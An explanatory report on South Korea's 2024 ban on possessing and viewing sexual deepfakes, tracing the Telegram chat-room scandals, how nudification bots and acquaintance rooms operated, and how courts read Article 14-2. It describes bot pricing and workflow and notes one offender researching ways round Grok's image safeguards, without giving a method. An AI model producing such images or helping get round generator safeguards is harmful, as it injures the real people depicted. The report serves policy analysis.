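# South Korea's 2024 ban on possessing and viewing sexual deepfakes, and what its enforcement record suggests for safeguards in image generators

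## The 2024 scandal and how the law followed it

In autumn 2024 South Korea made it a crime to possess, buy, store or view a sexual deepfake, meaning a sexual image or video of a real, identifiable person, made or altered with software without that person's consent. Making one in order to spread it had been an offence since 2020. Lawmakers extended the law after several weeks of public alarm in August and September, which began after journalists and volunteers uncovered chat rooms on the messaging app Telegram whose members traded fake nudes of classmates, teachers and other women they knew.

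Many of these images come from an image generator, an AI model or a service built on one that creates or edits pictures or video on request. An upstream restriction limits that tool, either technically, such as with a filter that blocks requests to undress someone in a photograph, or legally, such as with a ban on offering an app built for the purpose. Downstream liability means punishing the people who make, share, possess or view the images. Requiring a platform like Telegram to delete images doesn't fit neatly into either category, because the duty falls on a company but takes effect only after the images exist.

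Restrictions on image generators take effect before an image exists, while punishment of users comes after. Koreans have not settled whether their experience supports doing both or shows that punishment alone works well enough. *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that officials at a forum in August 2026 still cited easy-to-use AI tools and overseas platforms as reasons why removal and punishment were so hard.

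### The Nth Room case and the offence of 2020

The law grew out of an earlier Telegram scandal that mainly involved real images. In July 2019 two university students, reporting under the name Team Flame, found a network of chat rooms whose operators blackmailed women and girls into filming sexual and often violent material of themselves. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026), a history of digital sexual violence in Korea, describes how operators looked for young women who posted revealing pictures on social media, hacked them or posed as police officers, and then threatened to expose them. The operators used free rooms to advertise paid ones, where entry cost about 20,000 won (around $13.50) in gift certificates. The press called it the Nth Room case, and police arrested members of the ring in 2020.

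Public anger pushed the National Assembly, Korea's parliament, into a round of reforms, one of which created the false video offence (*heowi yeongsangmul*), Article 14-2 of the country's sexual crimes act. *경기도 딥페이크 성범죄 대응 현황과 과제* (백 and 박, 2025), a study for the women and family foundation of Gyeonggi, the province around Seoul, dates the article to 24 March 2020. The article covers photographs, video and voice recordings of a person that someone has edited into a sexual form against that person's will. It doesn't require the use of AI, so it covers crude cut-and-paste montages as well as a generator's output.

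The 2020 reforms made it a crime to possess, buy or view footage filmed without consent, as Cha and colleagues note, but for fakes they covered only making and distribution. Making a fake was a crime only if it was done "for the purpose of dissemination". *South Korea investigates Telegram over alleged sexual deepfakes* (Gong, 2024) lists this test among the rules still in force in September 2024. A man who made a fake nude of an adult colleague and kept it on his phone therefore fell outside these provisions, as did members of a chat room who only viewed such images.

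That gap stayed open for four years without much complaint. 백 and 박 attribute this partly to the most visible victims being K-pop idols and other entertainers, whose cases drew little public sympathy. People also tended to see a fake image as a less direct injury than a physical assault. Ordinary victims often did not report, because they expected the police to find nobody. Police received 156 reports in 2021 and 180 in 2023.

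### Universities, then schools

In May 2024 the broadcaster JTBC reported on a case at Seoul National University. Two graduates had made about 2,000 sexual deepfakes between July 2021 and April 2024 and posted them in dozens of Telegram rooms that they ran. 백 and 박 count 61 victims, 12 of whom had attended the university. The press named the case the "Seoul National University Nth Room", although these offenders used ordinary photographs and did not need to blackmail anyone into filming.

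The Associated Press article *In South Korea, deepfake porn wrecks women's lives and deepens gender conflict* tells the story of one victim, a 30-year-old doctoral student. In 2021 she received a batch of images on Telegram that combined photographs she had posted on KakaoTalk, the main Korean messaging app, with nude pictures of strangers. One was a screenshot of a chat room where 42 people were looking at the fakes. One of the suspects, a man who had attended her university, had allegedly sent her the images, but she had no meaningful memory of him. She lost a year of her studies, and in 2022 doctors diagnosed her with panic disorder and post-traumatic stress disorder. She said the images were very crude, but she was shocked that dozens of people, some of whom she probably knew, had used them to harass her, and better software would hardly have changed that.

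The second university case broke in August. Fifteen men, at least one of them a graduate of Inha University in Incheon, had made about 90 sexual deepfakes of 17 women students there and posted them about 270 times between November 2022 and August 2024. They also forged registration cards with the women's personal details. Reporters then found rooms named after about 70 universities across the country.

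The scandal then spread to schools. *President Yoon vows crackdown on deepfake porn* (Lee, 2024) described chat rooms connected to middle schools, high schools and military units, where members posted photographs of women they knew for use in deepfakes. On 25 August, a list of schools with suspected victims began to circulate on social media. Cha and colleagues write of victims at more than 500 schools, but the Associated Press noted that nobody had formally verified the lists. Many girls hurriedly took their pictures off Instagram and Facebook without waiting for verification.

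In Korea JoongAng Daily's *Schools do little to help victims of deepfake sex crimes*, a parent described a case like those behind the lists. A schoolmate from the next class, who knew the parent's daughter through social media, had put her face on naked bodies. The family reported it to the school violence committee, which left them to prove on their own what had happened. After two months, the committee moved the offender to another school.

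### How large it looked at the time

Nobody knew how many such rooms existed, since many were invitation-only. The authorities could count only the people who came forward, and that number depends on how willing people are to do so.

The best-known count is the Education Ministry's. By 27 August 2024 it had recorded 196 victims that year. By 6 September it had recorded 617 victims in 434 reports, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Education Reports 617 Victims of 'School Deepfake'*, which explained that one report can concern several victims. The victims were 588 students, 27 teachers and two other staff members. High schools accounted for 243 of the reports, middle schools for 179 and elementary schools for 12. Schools and education offices referred 350 cases for investigation.

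The ministry attributed the tripling in ten days to increased reporting, because schools had begun telling pupils how to report and victims had learned that they had to report to get help with deletion. That is more plausible than a sudden surge in abuse, and most of the 421 newly counted victims had probably been victims for some time. The count kept rising, but more slowly, and stood at 833 people in 504 reports by late September, according to Bernama's *799 Students Victimised by Deepfake Videos This Year* (2024).

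Some of the other numbers were less certain. A survey by the teachers' union found 517 victims, but the union counted both people who had seen a sexual deepfake of themselves and people who had received a threat about one. Asia Business Daily's *Jeon-gyo-jo, 517 Victims of 'School Deepfake'* reported that only 16 teachers and 13 students had seen an image themselves. Some of the threats may have had no image behind them, though they could still harm the students who received them.

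Figures from before the school panic are better evidence that the problem had grown. Gong reported that police received 297 reports of sexual deepfake crimes in the first seven months of 2024, against 180 in the whole of 2023. Over the same seven months, the media standards commission, which reviews illegal online content and asks platforms to remove it, received nearly 6,500 requests to act on sexual deepfakes, four times as many as a year earlier. The lists of late August came too late to explain either rise, though news of the Seoul National University case in May may account for part of the increase. The Korea Times' *Minors most vulnerable to deepfake sex crimes* (2024) reported that 781 people had contacted the state-run support centre for victims of online sexual abuse about deepfakes by 25 August, and that more than a third of them were minors.

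Foreign coverage relied on a different number, an estimate that South Koreans make up 53 percent of the people shown in deepfake pornography worldwide. It comes from a 2023 report by Security Hero, a company that the Korean press called a US cybersecurity firm and Euronews (2023) called a website for protecting people against online identity fraud. According to the Korea Times' *South Korea most targeted by deepfake crimes worldwide* (2024), the company examined ten deepfake pornography sites and 85 YouTube channels in July and August 2023. Eight of the ten people who appeared most often were South Korean singers.

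The 53 percent describes celebrity pornography on open websites. We can infer almost nothing from it about students whose faces circulated in closed Telegram rooms, and nothing about where the makers live, since K-pop has fans everywhere. The share also varies widely between samples. 백 and 박 compare it with a 2019 report by the Dutch firm Deeptrace, which examined a different set of sites and put the Korean share at 25 percent. The share may have doubled in four years, or the two firms may have counted different things.

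### From protest to statute

The government acted within days of the school list. On 27 August President Yoon Suk Yeol ordered a thorough investigation. The next day police began a seven-month crackdown on sexual deepfakes, due to run until the end of March 2025, and the media standards commission promised a 24-hour hotline for victims, as Inquirer's *S. Korea to ask Telegram to help tackle digital sex crimes* reported. On 29 August the ruling party and the government agreed on longer sentences. At its press conference the same day, the teachers' union called for possession and viewing to be punished. A task force of eleven ministries and agencies took up that proposal at its first meeting on 30 August, according to *Government plans to penalize production, possession of deepfake content*. On 2 September police announced an investigation of Telegram for aiding the spread of the images, the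 first by Korean police into the company.

Protesters wanted the same change in the law. Cha and colleagues write that in September a coalition of students from six women's universities brought 6,000 women to the streets around Hyehwa Station in Seoul, where they chanted "Punish creators, distributors, and viewers alike". They chose the site to recall the women's rallies held there in 2018 against hidden-camera filming.

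Many of them distrusted the government that was now promising to help. Yoon had said that structural sexism no longer existed in Korea and had pledged to abolish the gender equality ministry, which had been without a minister since February. Gong reported that the 2025 budget proposal cut funding for the support centre that deletes abusive images, even as its workload surged. Women's rights groups called sexism the root cause of the abuse. If they are right, longer sentences and safer software would not remove that cause, though either might still reduce the number of images.

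The National Assembly passed the ban on 26 September, a month and a day after the school list appeared. Asia Business Daily's *Sex Crime Prevention Law Passed by National Assembly* reports 241 votes in favour, none against and eight abstentions. According to Reuters' *South Korea to criminalise watching or possessing sexually explicit deepfakes* (2024), the amendment made possessing or viewing sexual deepfakes punishable by up to three years in prison and removed the need to prove that a maker intended to spread the image. It took effect on 16 October. Companion amendments of the same date gave local governments a role in deleting images and required police to ask the media standards commission to remove sexual material involving children.

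Lawmakers moved quickly and raised the penalties without first finding out what effect the old ones had. Han Min-kyung, a researcher whose work 백 and 박 summarise, pointed out that they had skipped any empirical study of how police and courts had handled false video cases since 2020.

On 6 November the task force published its full plan, with ten main tasks under four headings: punishment, platforms, victims and education. By then police had identified 506 people that year and formally made them suspects, 411 of them aged between 10 and 19. ABC News' *South Korea fights deepfake porn with tougher punishment and regulation* lists confiscation of profits, more aggressive fines for social media platforms and more compulsory lessons in schools among the measures. Platforms would also block suspect images before asking the regulator to review them, and would have 24 hours to delete anything it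 told them to remove, according to Yonhap's *Gov't to expand undercover investigations of deepfake sex crimes*. Only one of the ten tasks mentions AI in its title. It pairs research and development with "AI risk management" and is listed under victim protection.

One promise became law almost at once. Until then, police could go undercover in these cases only when the victims were minors. On 14 November the Assembly extended the power to cases with adult victims, with 272 of the 273 members present voting in favour, as *Undercover probes of digital sex crimes permitted* (2024) reported. Less than three weeks later Yoon declared martial law. 백 and 박 write that sexual deepfakes lost public attention again during the impeachment and change of government that followed.

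## How the images are made and passed around on Telegram

A sexual deepfake usually starts with an ordinary photograph. One victim in the Seoul National University case accused the offender of taking screenshots of her KakaoTalk profile pictures, according to The Star's *Men jailed over deepfake porn* (2024). The Japan Times (2024) listed school photographs, selfies and military headshots among the pictures that offenders used. Victims may learn of the deepfake only by chance. In ZDNet Korea's *어느 날 내가 딥페이크 피해자가 됐다* (2026), a friend messages the victim about a strange picture going around Telegram and asks whether the face is the victim's.

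Keeping photographs away from strangers offers limited protection, because the offender is often someone the victim knows. Daum's *Gov't claims aside, students receive slaps on wrist for deepfake porn* mentions a student who used profile pictures from a teacher's private account. Gong reported that some offenders secretly photograph women at home or in school. Army Technology describes a Telegram channel whose members traded pictures of servicewomen in uniform, along with personal details that only officers and non-commissioned officers could look up on the military intranet.

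The person who has the photograph can then turn it into a fake by using an app or a general image service, uploading it to a Telegram bot, or asking another member of a chat room to do it.

### A bot with 227,000 users

A Telegram bot is an automated account that responds to users' messages. Some bots are nudification tools, which are apps, websites or chat bots made to turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. Hankyoreh's *With a click, 220,000+ member Telegram room generates illegal deepfake porn* describes the Seoul newspaper's test of one such bot on 21 August 2024, four days before the list of schools began to circulate. The newspaper reached the bot's channel through a link on X, where one post with such a link had become a "trending post". The channel's opening message invited users to "upload a photograph of a woman you like". The newspaper uploaded an AI-generated picture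 of a woman and got a nude version back within five seconds. Users could also customise parts of the body.

The first two images were free. After that, each one cost a "diamond", a token priced at 49 US cents (about 650 won). Users had to buy at least ten diamonds and could pay only in cryptocurrency. They earned free diamonds by inviting friends. Entry to a paid Nth Room in 2019 cost 20,000 won, enough to buy about thirty images at this price.

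The Korea Daily's *Generative AI drives surge in deepfake porn in South Korea* describes a similar test, in which a bot took 30 seconds and charged the same 49 cents per photograph, with prices starting at $4.90. The two newspapers may have found the same service, or two services run by one supplier. Searching Telegram for words such as "deepfake" brought up hundreds of channels and chats promoting such generators.

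The Japan Times described a channel with more than 220,000 participants where people reportedly created and shared images. According to Hankyoreh, however, members could not send each other messages or pictures, so the channel worked as a shop, and anything customers did with their purchases happened elsewhere. The figure of 227,000 members is also a poor measure of how many Koreans were offending. Hankyoreh thought members probably came from various countries, and we can't tell from the count how many of them ever uploaded a photograph. But the channel's size does show that a large business was operating openly, within easy reach of any Korean teenager with a phone.

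### Rooms for people who know the same woman

The images of classmates and colleagues circulated in smaller rooms where members could post. Asia Economy's *Over 200 Middle and High Schools... Deepfake 'Gyeopjijinbang' Shock Spreads* explains how the *gyeopjiin* (mutual acquaintance) rooms worked. A member posted a woman's personal details in his region's room to find out whether anyone else knew her. When someone did, members combined photographs from her social media with pornography and exchanged the results. They then reposted the images in other rooms, which they called "acquaintance humiliation rooms" and "acquaintance preservation rooms".

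The newspaper found ten regional rooms with 8,397 members between them. With a nationwide room and the university rooms, the total came to about 20,000. The newspaper expected the real number to be higher, since many regional rooms had sub-rooms for particular schools and neighbourhoods. But it may also have been lower, because the total probably counts people once for each room they joined. A separate room with nearly 8,000 members existed just to share entry links so that people could move between regions.

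Organising rooms this way gave the fakes an audience that knew the victim. Unlike a fake nude of a singer, which can circulate among strangers, a fake of a student at a particular high school mainly interests people who might meet her. Members therefore traded information as well as pictures. Fortune (2024) reported that police had found a group of 1,200 members who shared addresses and student IDs alongside the deepfakes. The military channel had about 850 members and at least 30 victims. Some members sent in photographs of servicewomen with their names, ages, ranks, telephone numbers and Instagram handles, and others made the fakes.

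Restricting image generators could have kept some of the fakes out of these rooms, but not the addresses and phone numbers, which can expose a woman to harassment even without a fake.

### How people move between roles

Someone runs the bot and collects the money, and someone opens chat rooms and decides who gets in. Other people supply photographs, pay for fakes or only look at them. One person can easily do several of these things, and some rooms required members to do so.

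Asia Economy's *Repeated Deletions and Quiz Creation... Deepfake Crimes Escalate to Evade Crackdown* describes a "verification room" whose operators interviewed applicants at the end of August 2024. They asked for high school students who had many deepfakes and would keep uploading. Applicants also had to send 300 illegal photographs before they could enter, so even those who only wanted to view images had to distribute them first.

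Korean sites used this kind of rule long before image generators existed. Cha and colleagues recount that Soranet, a pornography site that ran for 17 years until 2016, gave full access only to "creators", users who had earned that rank by submitting voyeuristic pictures such as hidden-camera footage. The rule keeps new material coming in. It probably also discourages members from going to the police, since each has something to hide.

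According to Seoul Shinmun's *“여친은 공공재”… 연인 사진으로 음란물 만든 그놈들* (2026), prosecutors accuse a man in his twenties of posting an ex-partner's photographs in a Telegram room and commissioning deepfakes of her 19 times. They also accuse him of obtaining photographs with a hacking app, making threats and spreading images. In this account he was mainly a supplier and customer, and he could have done all of this without using an image generator himself.

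The Korea Times (2024) reported that a second-year high school student in Busan put the faces of girls from his own and nearby schools into pornographic videos and sold them. Three other teenagers allegedly sold about 1,380 deepfake videos of celebrities through their own Telegram channel between November 2023 and July 2024, according to Daum's *Teenagers arrested for trading deepfake sex videos of celebrities*.

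Makers also ran their own rooms. Moon (2025), in *Cheap AI tools fuel teen-driven rise in deepfake sex crimes*, describes a 15-year-old who made 590 videos of celebrities and had more than 800 users across three channels. In January 2026, a court in Uijeongbu, north of Seoul, sentenced a man who had made about 330 fakes while running a Telegram room for about four months. Helena-son (2026), in *man who created deepfakes of aespa and le sserafim receives suspended sentence*, reports that he used the faces of both celebrities and people he knew. He opened the room in December 2024, less than two months after the ban on possession and viewing took effect.

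A Seoul police officer allegedly combined nearly all of these roles. Jung (2026), in *Police officer arrested over AI-generated sexual deepfakes*, writes that investigators suspect him of making more than 400 deepfakes of people he knew between March 2022 and July 2026, and of sharing dozens on Telegram. The search warrant cited only three images, but investigators found about 2,600 deepfakes in his possession. The images a person posts in a room can therefore be a very small part of what he has. Even if the officer had kept every fake he made, around 2,000 must have come from other people.

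Some people make deepfakes without using Telegram rooms. A 30-year-old graduate student made 1,141 sexual deepfakes of seven people, including colleagues in his university laboratory, over six months from November 2025. The court found no evidence that he had distributed any (Park, 2026, *International student gets 18 months for creating 1,100 deepfakes of colleagues*). Closing Telegram rooms would not have affected this case, because only a restriction on the tool or his own fear of punishment could have stopped him from making the images.

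In another case, Moon reports that four teenagers pressured victims into filming real sexual material by falsely telling them that fake videos of them were already circulating. The fake videos may never have existed. The teenagers produced 79 recordings in ten months. Limits on image generators could hardly have prevented this, except perhaps by making the lie less believable.

### Why closing one room changes little

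In the five days from 24 August 2024, as the press and volunteers exposed the rooms, 19 large ones disappeared. Asia Economy found that operators deleted rooms to avoid the police and reopened some under the same name within days. The operators of one room labeled it "Season 7" because they had deleted and reopened it six times. Reopened rooms grew to more than ten sub-rooms in a day, again sorted by region and university.

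Operators also tightened security. To enter a room for fakes of journalists, people had to fill in the blank in an insult about feminists. An influencer known as Queen Archive, who was collecting evidence from the 19 rooms, said that only two were still running by 28 August. The rooms had scattered because of the publicity, and operators had learned from it to hide the new ones better.

Deleting a room does not delete the copies that members have saved, which they can post in another room or send to a friend. Offenders in the school cases also used ordinary group chats and an anonymous messaging app. A teenager jailed in September 2026 had spread fakes of five teachers on social media and supplied fakes of six other people, including middle school girls, to a Telegram room, according to Seoul Shinmun's *딥페이크로 교사 성착취물 제작한 10대 법정 구속* (2026).

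Demand for a video can last as long as copies of it exist. Truthdig's *Inside South Korea’s Thriving Digital Sex Abuse Machine* (2026) quotes chat logs in which members ask to see a woman's video again and discuss the city where she changed schools.

Removal works better on the open web than on encrypted apps. The state-run support centre for victims took down 318,000 videos and photographs in 2025, a figure that includes hidden-camera footage and real intimate images, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea’s women web sleuths fight AI deepfake porn* (2026). But one woman helped by the centre said that her deepfakes had circulated on encrypted apps that its specialists could not reach. Foreign websites also rarely comply with removal requests, an official of the media standards commission told the August 2026 forum, as The Korea Times reported. The commission can ask Korean internet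 providers to block a page, but the original stays online, where people can still copy it.

The same things happen without AI and on platforms other than Telegram. Cha and colleagues write that the commission tried more than 200 times to block Soranet, whose servers were abroad, but the administrators kept changing the web address and announcing each new one on Twitter. Pressure from campaigners eventually helped to shut the site down, but much of the abuse continued elsewhere. This movement of blocked or deterred users to other tools or platforms is called displacement.

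The copies and the people who hold them are scattered, but the chain is not entirely decentralised, because a single company runs Telegram. Its end-to-end encryption covers only one-to-one "secret chats", so the company can remove what people post in groups and channels. Gong reported that it deleted 25 deepfakes in 2024 after the commission specified them. 404 Media's *100,000 People Are Using a Telegram Bot That Makes AI Cumshot Videos* gives an example from outside Korea. When a reporter asked about a bot that made sexual videos of real people, Telegram asked for its name and removed it. The company could act, but did so only after a journalist had published a story. A later section covers how far Telegram cooperates with Korean police.

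Removing a bot does not necessarily put its operator out of business. In *Telegram deepfake bots are built to survive takedowns*, a June 2026 review for the Centre for Information Resilience, an investigative organisation, Jarvis found that the Telegram account was typically only a shopfront, while the code, payment system and image generator ran elsewhere. The review was not specific to Korea. Many bots had serial numbers in their names, which suggests that operators replaced them one after another as Telegram removed them. Backup websites directed customers to the replacements. Some operators may just resell images from a larger service.

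Jarvis argues that the audience, the payment route and the supply of images are harder to rebuild than a bot, so enforcement should aim at those three. That seems right, and payments give Telegram another point of control. The company says that digital goods sold through bots must be paid for in Stars, its in-app currency. But some operators also advertise payment in cryptocurrency, and the bot that Hankyoreh tested in 2024 accepted only cryptocurrency.

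### What Korean cases reveal about the tools

Reports of Korean cases rarely name the software. The police officer allegedly used "AI applications", and the man in Uijeongbu used "editing software". OECD's *Teenagers Arrested for Deepfake Sexual Abuse on Telegram*, a summary of press coverage about a high school student who made about 500 deepfakes, mentions only "AI platforms". The Busan student used "deep learning technology", a term that covers almost any deepfake program of the past decade.

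The law may partly explain why there is so little evidence about which programs were used. Since the false video offence does not depend on the method, prosecutors have to prove what the defendant made but have little need to prove which program made it. Researchers therefore have a large Korean record for studying sentencing but little evidence for studying safeguards in generators.

In the most informative case, investigators found that the graduate student had searched for ways to get past the safeguards in Grok, a general-purpose chatbot that can also generate images. Park does not say that Grok produced any of the 1,141 files. The student may have found a way around the safeguards, or he may have given up and used another tool. Either way, he thought the safeguards enough of an obstacle to research. He still made the images, though the safeguards may have slowed him down.

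Telegram bots were available and popular, but there is much less evidence about who used them. Hankyoreh and the Korea Daily showed that anyone could get a fake nude from one in seconds. No particular bot is identified as the source of the images in any of the individual cases above, and none of the defendants is accused of running one.

These cases don't mention any open-weight models by name, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter, but offenders may still have used them. The bot that 404 Media described ran on an open video model that its developers had released only the month before. Its customers didn't need to know that, and a police officer who searched a customer's phone would have found a Telegram chat and some videos. A case file that mentions only a "bot" or "app" does not identify the model behind it, which could have been open-weight or hosted on its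 provider's servers, where the provider can check each request and result.

Some of the images may not have come from a generator. "Editing software" could mean an ordinary photo editor, and the doctoral student who received fakes of herself in 2021 found them very crude. Generators have since made fakes much easier to produce. Cho Seung-no, who leads a cybercrime investigation team in the Seoul police, told the August forum that offenders can now get the videos they want with "just a few prompts". Restrictions on generators would therefore probably matter more for recent cases than for those from 2021, but the reports don't give enough detail to judge how much more.

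### Where the chain can be interrupted

An image generator's provider and Telegram can each affect thousands of users with one decision, while police and victims mostly have to deal with people and images one at a time.

| Point in the chain | Who controls it | What limits that control |
|---|---|---|
| Source photograph | The person in it, their contacts, social media companies | Acquaintances can save or take pictures themselves |
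| Image generator | The provider of a hosted generator; whoever runs a copy of an open-weight model | Users can switch tools, and nobody can recall a downloaded model |
| Bot on Telegram | The bot's operator and Telegram | Operators launch replacements |
| Payment | Telegram for Stars; wallet and payment companies for other routes | Free credits, and operators who switch to cryptocurrency |
| Links to bots and rooms | X, search engines, Telegram, operators of link-sharing rooms | Members pass on new links privately |
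| Chat room | The room's operator and Telegram | Operators reopen rooms within days, with stricter entry rules |
| Copies on websites | The site's owner; Korean internet providers, for access from Korea | Foreign sites rarely comply, and blocked pages stay online |
| Copies on personal devices | The person who holds them; police with a warrant | Police must first identify the person |

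## What the amended law punishes

The 2024 ban is a single paragraph in Article 14-2 of the Act on Special Cases Concerning the Punishment of Sexual Crimes. The Korea Legislation Research Institute's English contents page (2024) still lists the article as "Distribution of False Video Products", a title that suited the original text better. CBS News' *South Korea set to criminalize possessing or watching sexually explicit deepfake videos* (2024) reported a maximum penalty of five years in prison or a fine of about $38,000 (50 million won) for the conduct the original text covered.

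The amendment raised the maximum prison term for making a fake to seven years, the same penalty as for illegally filming someone, as The Asia Business Daily's *Possession and Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Crime Material Punished* (2024) noted. Under the old article, only people who distributed fakes online for profit faced up to seven years, according to a translation on the legal website thanktolaw.

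| Conduct | Article 14-2 until 15 October 2024 | Article 14-2 from 16 October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Making a fake in order to distribute it | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Making a fake with no intent to distribute it | No offence | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
| Distributing a fake | Up to 5 years or 50 million won | Up to 7 years or 50 million won |
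| Possessing, buying, storing or viewing a fake | No offence | Up to 3 years or 30 million won |

Prosecutors no longer have to prove that a person who made a sexual deepfake intended to distribute it. Han Min-kyung, who had criticised lawmakers for skipping an empirical study, later examined 124 first-instance judgments on Article 14-2, covering 129 defendants. According to 백 and 박's summary, intent to distribute was decisive for a guilty verdict under the old law, and judges interpreted it strictly.

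### What counts as a false video

The article covers existing recordings of real people that have been edited in a way that could arouse sexual desire or shame, as well as copies of the edited result. Hankyoreh tested a Telegram bot with a picture of an AI-generated woman, and the result was not a false video under the article because it showed no real person.

An offender can violate Article 14-2 without using software. In August 2025 the Supreme Court, in 대법원 (2025), let stand a conviction under the article for two pictures of a minor. One combined the victim's face with an unknown woman's body. For the other, the offender posed part of a man's body against an existing photograph of the victim and photographed the two together. Han found that most of the material in the 124 judgments was similarly crude, consisting of composites or pictures that the offender had soiled with bodily fluids.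 The article therefore covers a good deal of abuse that no restriction on image generators could prevent.

Only the consent of the person shown counts. Posting a selfie does not mean agreeing to have it turned into a nude. The new paragraph also covers a fake that the person agreed to have made but not distributed. If a couple make one together and one of them later posts it without the other's agreement, people who knowingly save it can commit the offence.

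The law's scope is unclear in places. Jeong Gyeong-hwan, whose 2025 article 백 and 박 also summarise, wants the law to define sexually exploitative material more precisely, specify what counts as "composite", and settle whether the victim must be identifiable. These questions matter more now that the provision covers people who only received an image.

### Possessing and viewing

In April 2026, the Supreme Court explained that a person possesses an image by bringing it under their own control and keeping it there (대법원, 2026). The defendant had saved 195 fakes on his phone between May 2019 and December 2020, the first made with the face of a woman from his university department. Investigators seized the phone on 16 December 2024, exactly two months after the new offence took effect.

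An appeal court had acquitted him of possessing the fakes because prosecutors had not shown that he did anything new to keep or strengthen his control over them after the law changed. The Supreme Court overturned the acquittal because possession is a continuing offence, which lasts until the person's control ends. Leaving the files on the phone after 16 October 2024 was therefore enough. The court also held that he could not be punished for possessing them before that date, and sent the case back for a new decision.

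The ruling makes the ban much broader than one covering only newly acquired images. Anyone who had old fakes on a phone that October, and knew what they were, had to delete them or commit an offence by keeping them.

The 2026 judgment does not define viewing. The paragraph lists it after possessing, buying and storing, without setting a minimum time or requiring a download or payment. On that wording, watching a clip once in a chat room counts as viewing, even if the viewer keeps no copy.

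### What happened to "knowingly"

On 25 September 2024, the National Assembly's Legislation and Judiciary Committee added the word "knowingly" to the new paragraph. Some lawmakers feared that police would investigate people who had stored or viewed a fake without realising what it was. Others objected that the word would clash with existing law and legal terminology. They may have been thinking of Article 14 of the same Act, where the offence of possessing illegally filmed footage does not include the word. Adding it only to the new offence might have suggested that the older one required no knowledge.

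On 26 September, a day after the word "knowingly" was added to the bill, the opposition proposed an amendment to delete it, and the Assembly passed the bill without it, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Possession or Viewing of Deepfake Sexual Exploitation Material Punishable by Imprisonment*. The newspaper concluded that people could now be punished even if they did not know they were looking at a deepfake.

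English-language coverage could easily have misled readers on this point. The Korea Times' *Parliamentary committee passes bill imposing imprisonment for possessing or viewing deepfake sex* correctly described the committee's safeguard for people who "unknowingly" viewed such material. But on the evening of the final vote, Daum's *Assembly passes bills to toughen punishment for deepfake sex crimes* (2024), a Korea Herald story, wrongly described that safeguard as part of the law.

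The Supreme Court's 2026 judgment set out the offence without the word "knowingly", so the last account was wrong about the text. But the court also held that possession begins when a person starts to keep an image knowing that it is a false video, so the first account was wrong about the effect of deleting the word. The holding fits the general rule in Korea's Criminal Act, which does not punish people who were unaware of the facts that make up an offence unless a statute provides otherwise. The defendant had made fakes himself, so his knowledge was hardly in doubt and the court did not have to decide a case of real ignorance. Still, its wording would make it hard to punish someone who did not know what a file contained.

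Prosecutors therefore have to prove much the same things with or without the word. They must show that the image is a false video, that the accused possessed, bought, stored or viewed it, and that the accused knew what it was. Few people will admit that they knew, so prosecutors will usually have to prove it from the circumstances, such as the name of the room, the messages around the picture, or the fact that the accused knew the victim. A member of an "acquaintance humiliation room", for example, would find it hard to claim that he expected anything else. Someone who finds a convincing clip of a stranger on a pornography site has a better defence, because he may have taken it for a real video made with consent, and that defence will become more believable as image generators improve.

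### When the victim is under 19

Korea has a separate and much harsher law on sexual material involving children. UNODC's *Act on the Protection of Children and Juveniles Against Sexual Abuse*, an older English text of that law, defines children and juveniles as people under 19. The penalties in its Article 11, as 백 and 박 print them, are minimum terms, with no option of a fine:

- making sexually exploitative material of a minor: life, or at least five years in prison
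- selling it, or distributing it for profit: at least five years
- distributing it without a profit motive: at least three years
- buying, possessing or viewing it: at least one year

In 2024 the Assembly also made it a crime to use such material to threaten or coerce the minor it depicts, with minimum prison terms of three years for threats and five for coercion.

A sexual deepfake of a 16-year-old does not automatically fall under this law. The Act covers material that shows sexual acts and contains either a child who appears in it or a person or depiction that viewers would clearly recognise as a child. The Supreme Court held in 2025 that a real child does not "appear" in a composite or deepfake, because the image is created. A deepfake can still qualify as a depiction of a child. To decide whether the depiction is clearly recognisable as a child, a court considers the apparent age and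 physical development of the person shown, the victim's real age and identity, where the image came from, how it was made, and the setting.

Neither picture in that case met the test. The courts acquitted the defendant of making child sexual exploitation material, a crime that carries at least five years in prison, and convicted him under Article 14-2.

The penalties for viewers differ just as much. Someone who looks at a composite of a classmate may face a fine under Article 14-2, or at least a year in prison under the child-protection law if the fake shows her in a sexual act. This distinction does not match the harm to a victim at school very well, because both kinds of image can humiliate her in front of the same people. It comes from a definition that lawmakers wrote mainly with recordings and drawings of sexual acts in mind.

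Before the 2024 amendment, the child-protection law punished people who viewed sexual deepfakes of minors, which made the lack of a penalty for viewing those of adults look odd. *Ex-Girlfriend and Unspecified Women's Sexual Exploitation 'Deepfake' Viewers Cannot Be Punished* (Jo and Jang, 2022) describes a man who spread fakes of an ex-girlfriend on Instagram. Police sent his case to prosecutors, but people who viewed the fakes had committed no crime because the victim was an adult.

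### Scrolling past, saving and making

If a member of a Telegram room scrolls past a sexual deepfake of an adult woman without saving it or writing anything, he may have "viewed" it. A prosecutor would have to show that the picture appeared on his screen, that he looked at it and that he knew what it was. If a friend had added him to an ordinary group chat and the picture appeared without warning, he would not have known what it was until he saw it. His legal position would be worse if he stayed and opened the next one. He probably does not possess the image, since he has not brought it under his control. But messaging apps can save copies automatically, and a court might then have to decide whether he meant to keep one.

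A member who saves the picture is much easier to prosecute, because the file on his phone is evidence that he had it and the offence continues for as long as he keeps it. The most a court can give him is three years in prison, or a 30 million won fine instead. Forwarding the picture also counts as distribution, which raises the maximum prison term to seven years.

Someone who makes a fake of a colleague and keeps it to himself, as the graduate student with 1,141 fakes did, now faces up to seven years in prison. That is more than twice the maximum for a member who saves a fake made by someone else.

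A man who made a fake for his own use in early 2024 did not break Article 14-2 by making it, and the amendment cannot be applied retroactively to punish him for that. But if he still has the file, he is now committing the possession offence, as the defendant in the 2026 case did.

### Images and posts that the article misses

Article 14-2 is written for edits to an existing recording of a person. An image generator can sometimes produce a recognisable celebrity from a written description alone, because it learned the face from pictures in its training data. 백 and 박 conclude that the article does not cover such "composites without an original". They expect more people to make these images to avoid the law, and point out that they do the same harm as edited recordings and work just as well for blackmail.

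A prosecutor could argue that the model's output is a processed version of the photographs it learned the face from. A court might accept this, but Korean judges have interpreted similar wording narrowly. In an October 2024 ruling on the related offence of illegal filming, the Supreme Court held that filming "a person's body" means filming the body itself, and that recording an existing image of it is not enough (대법원, 2024).

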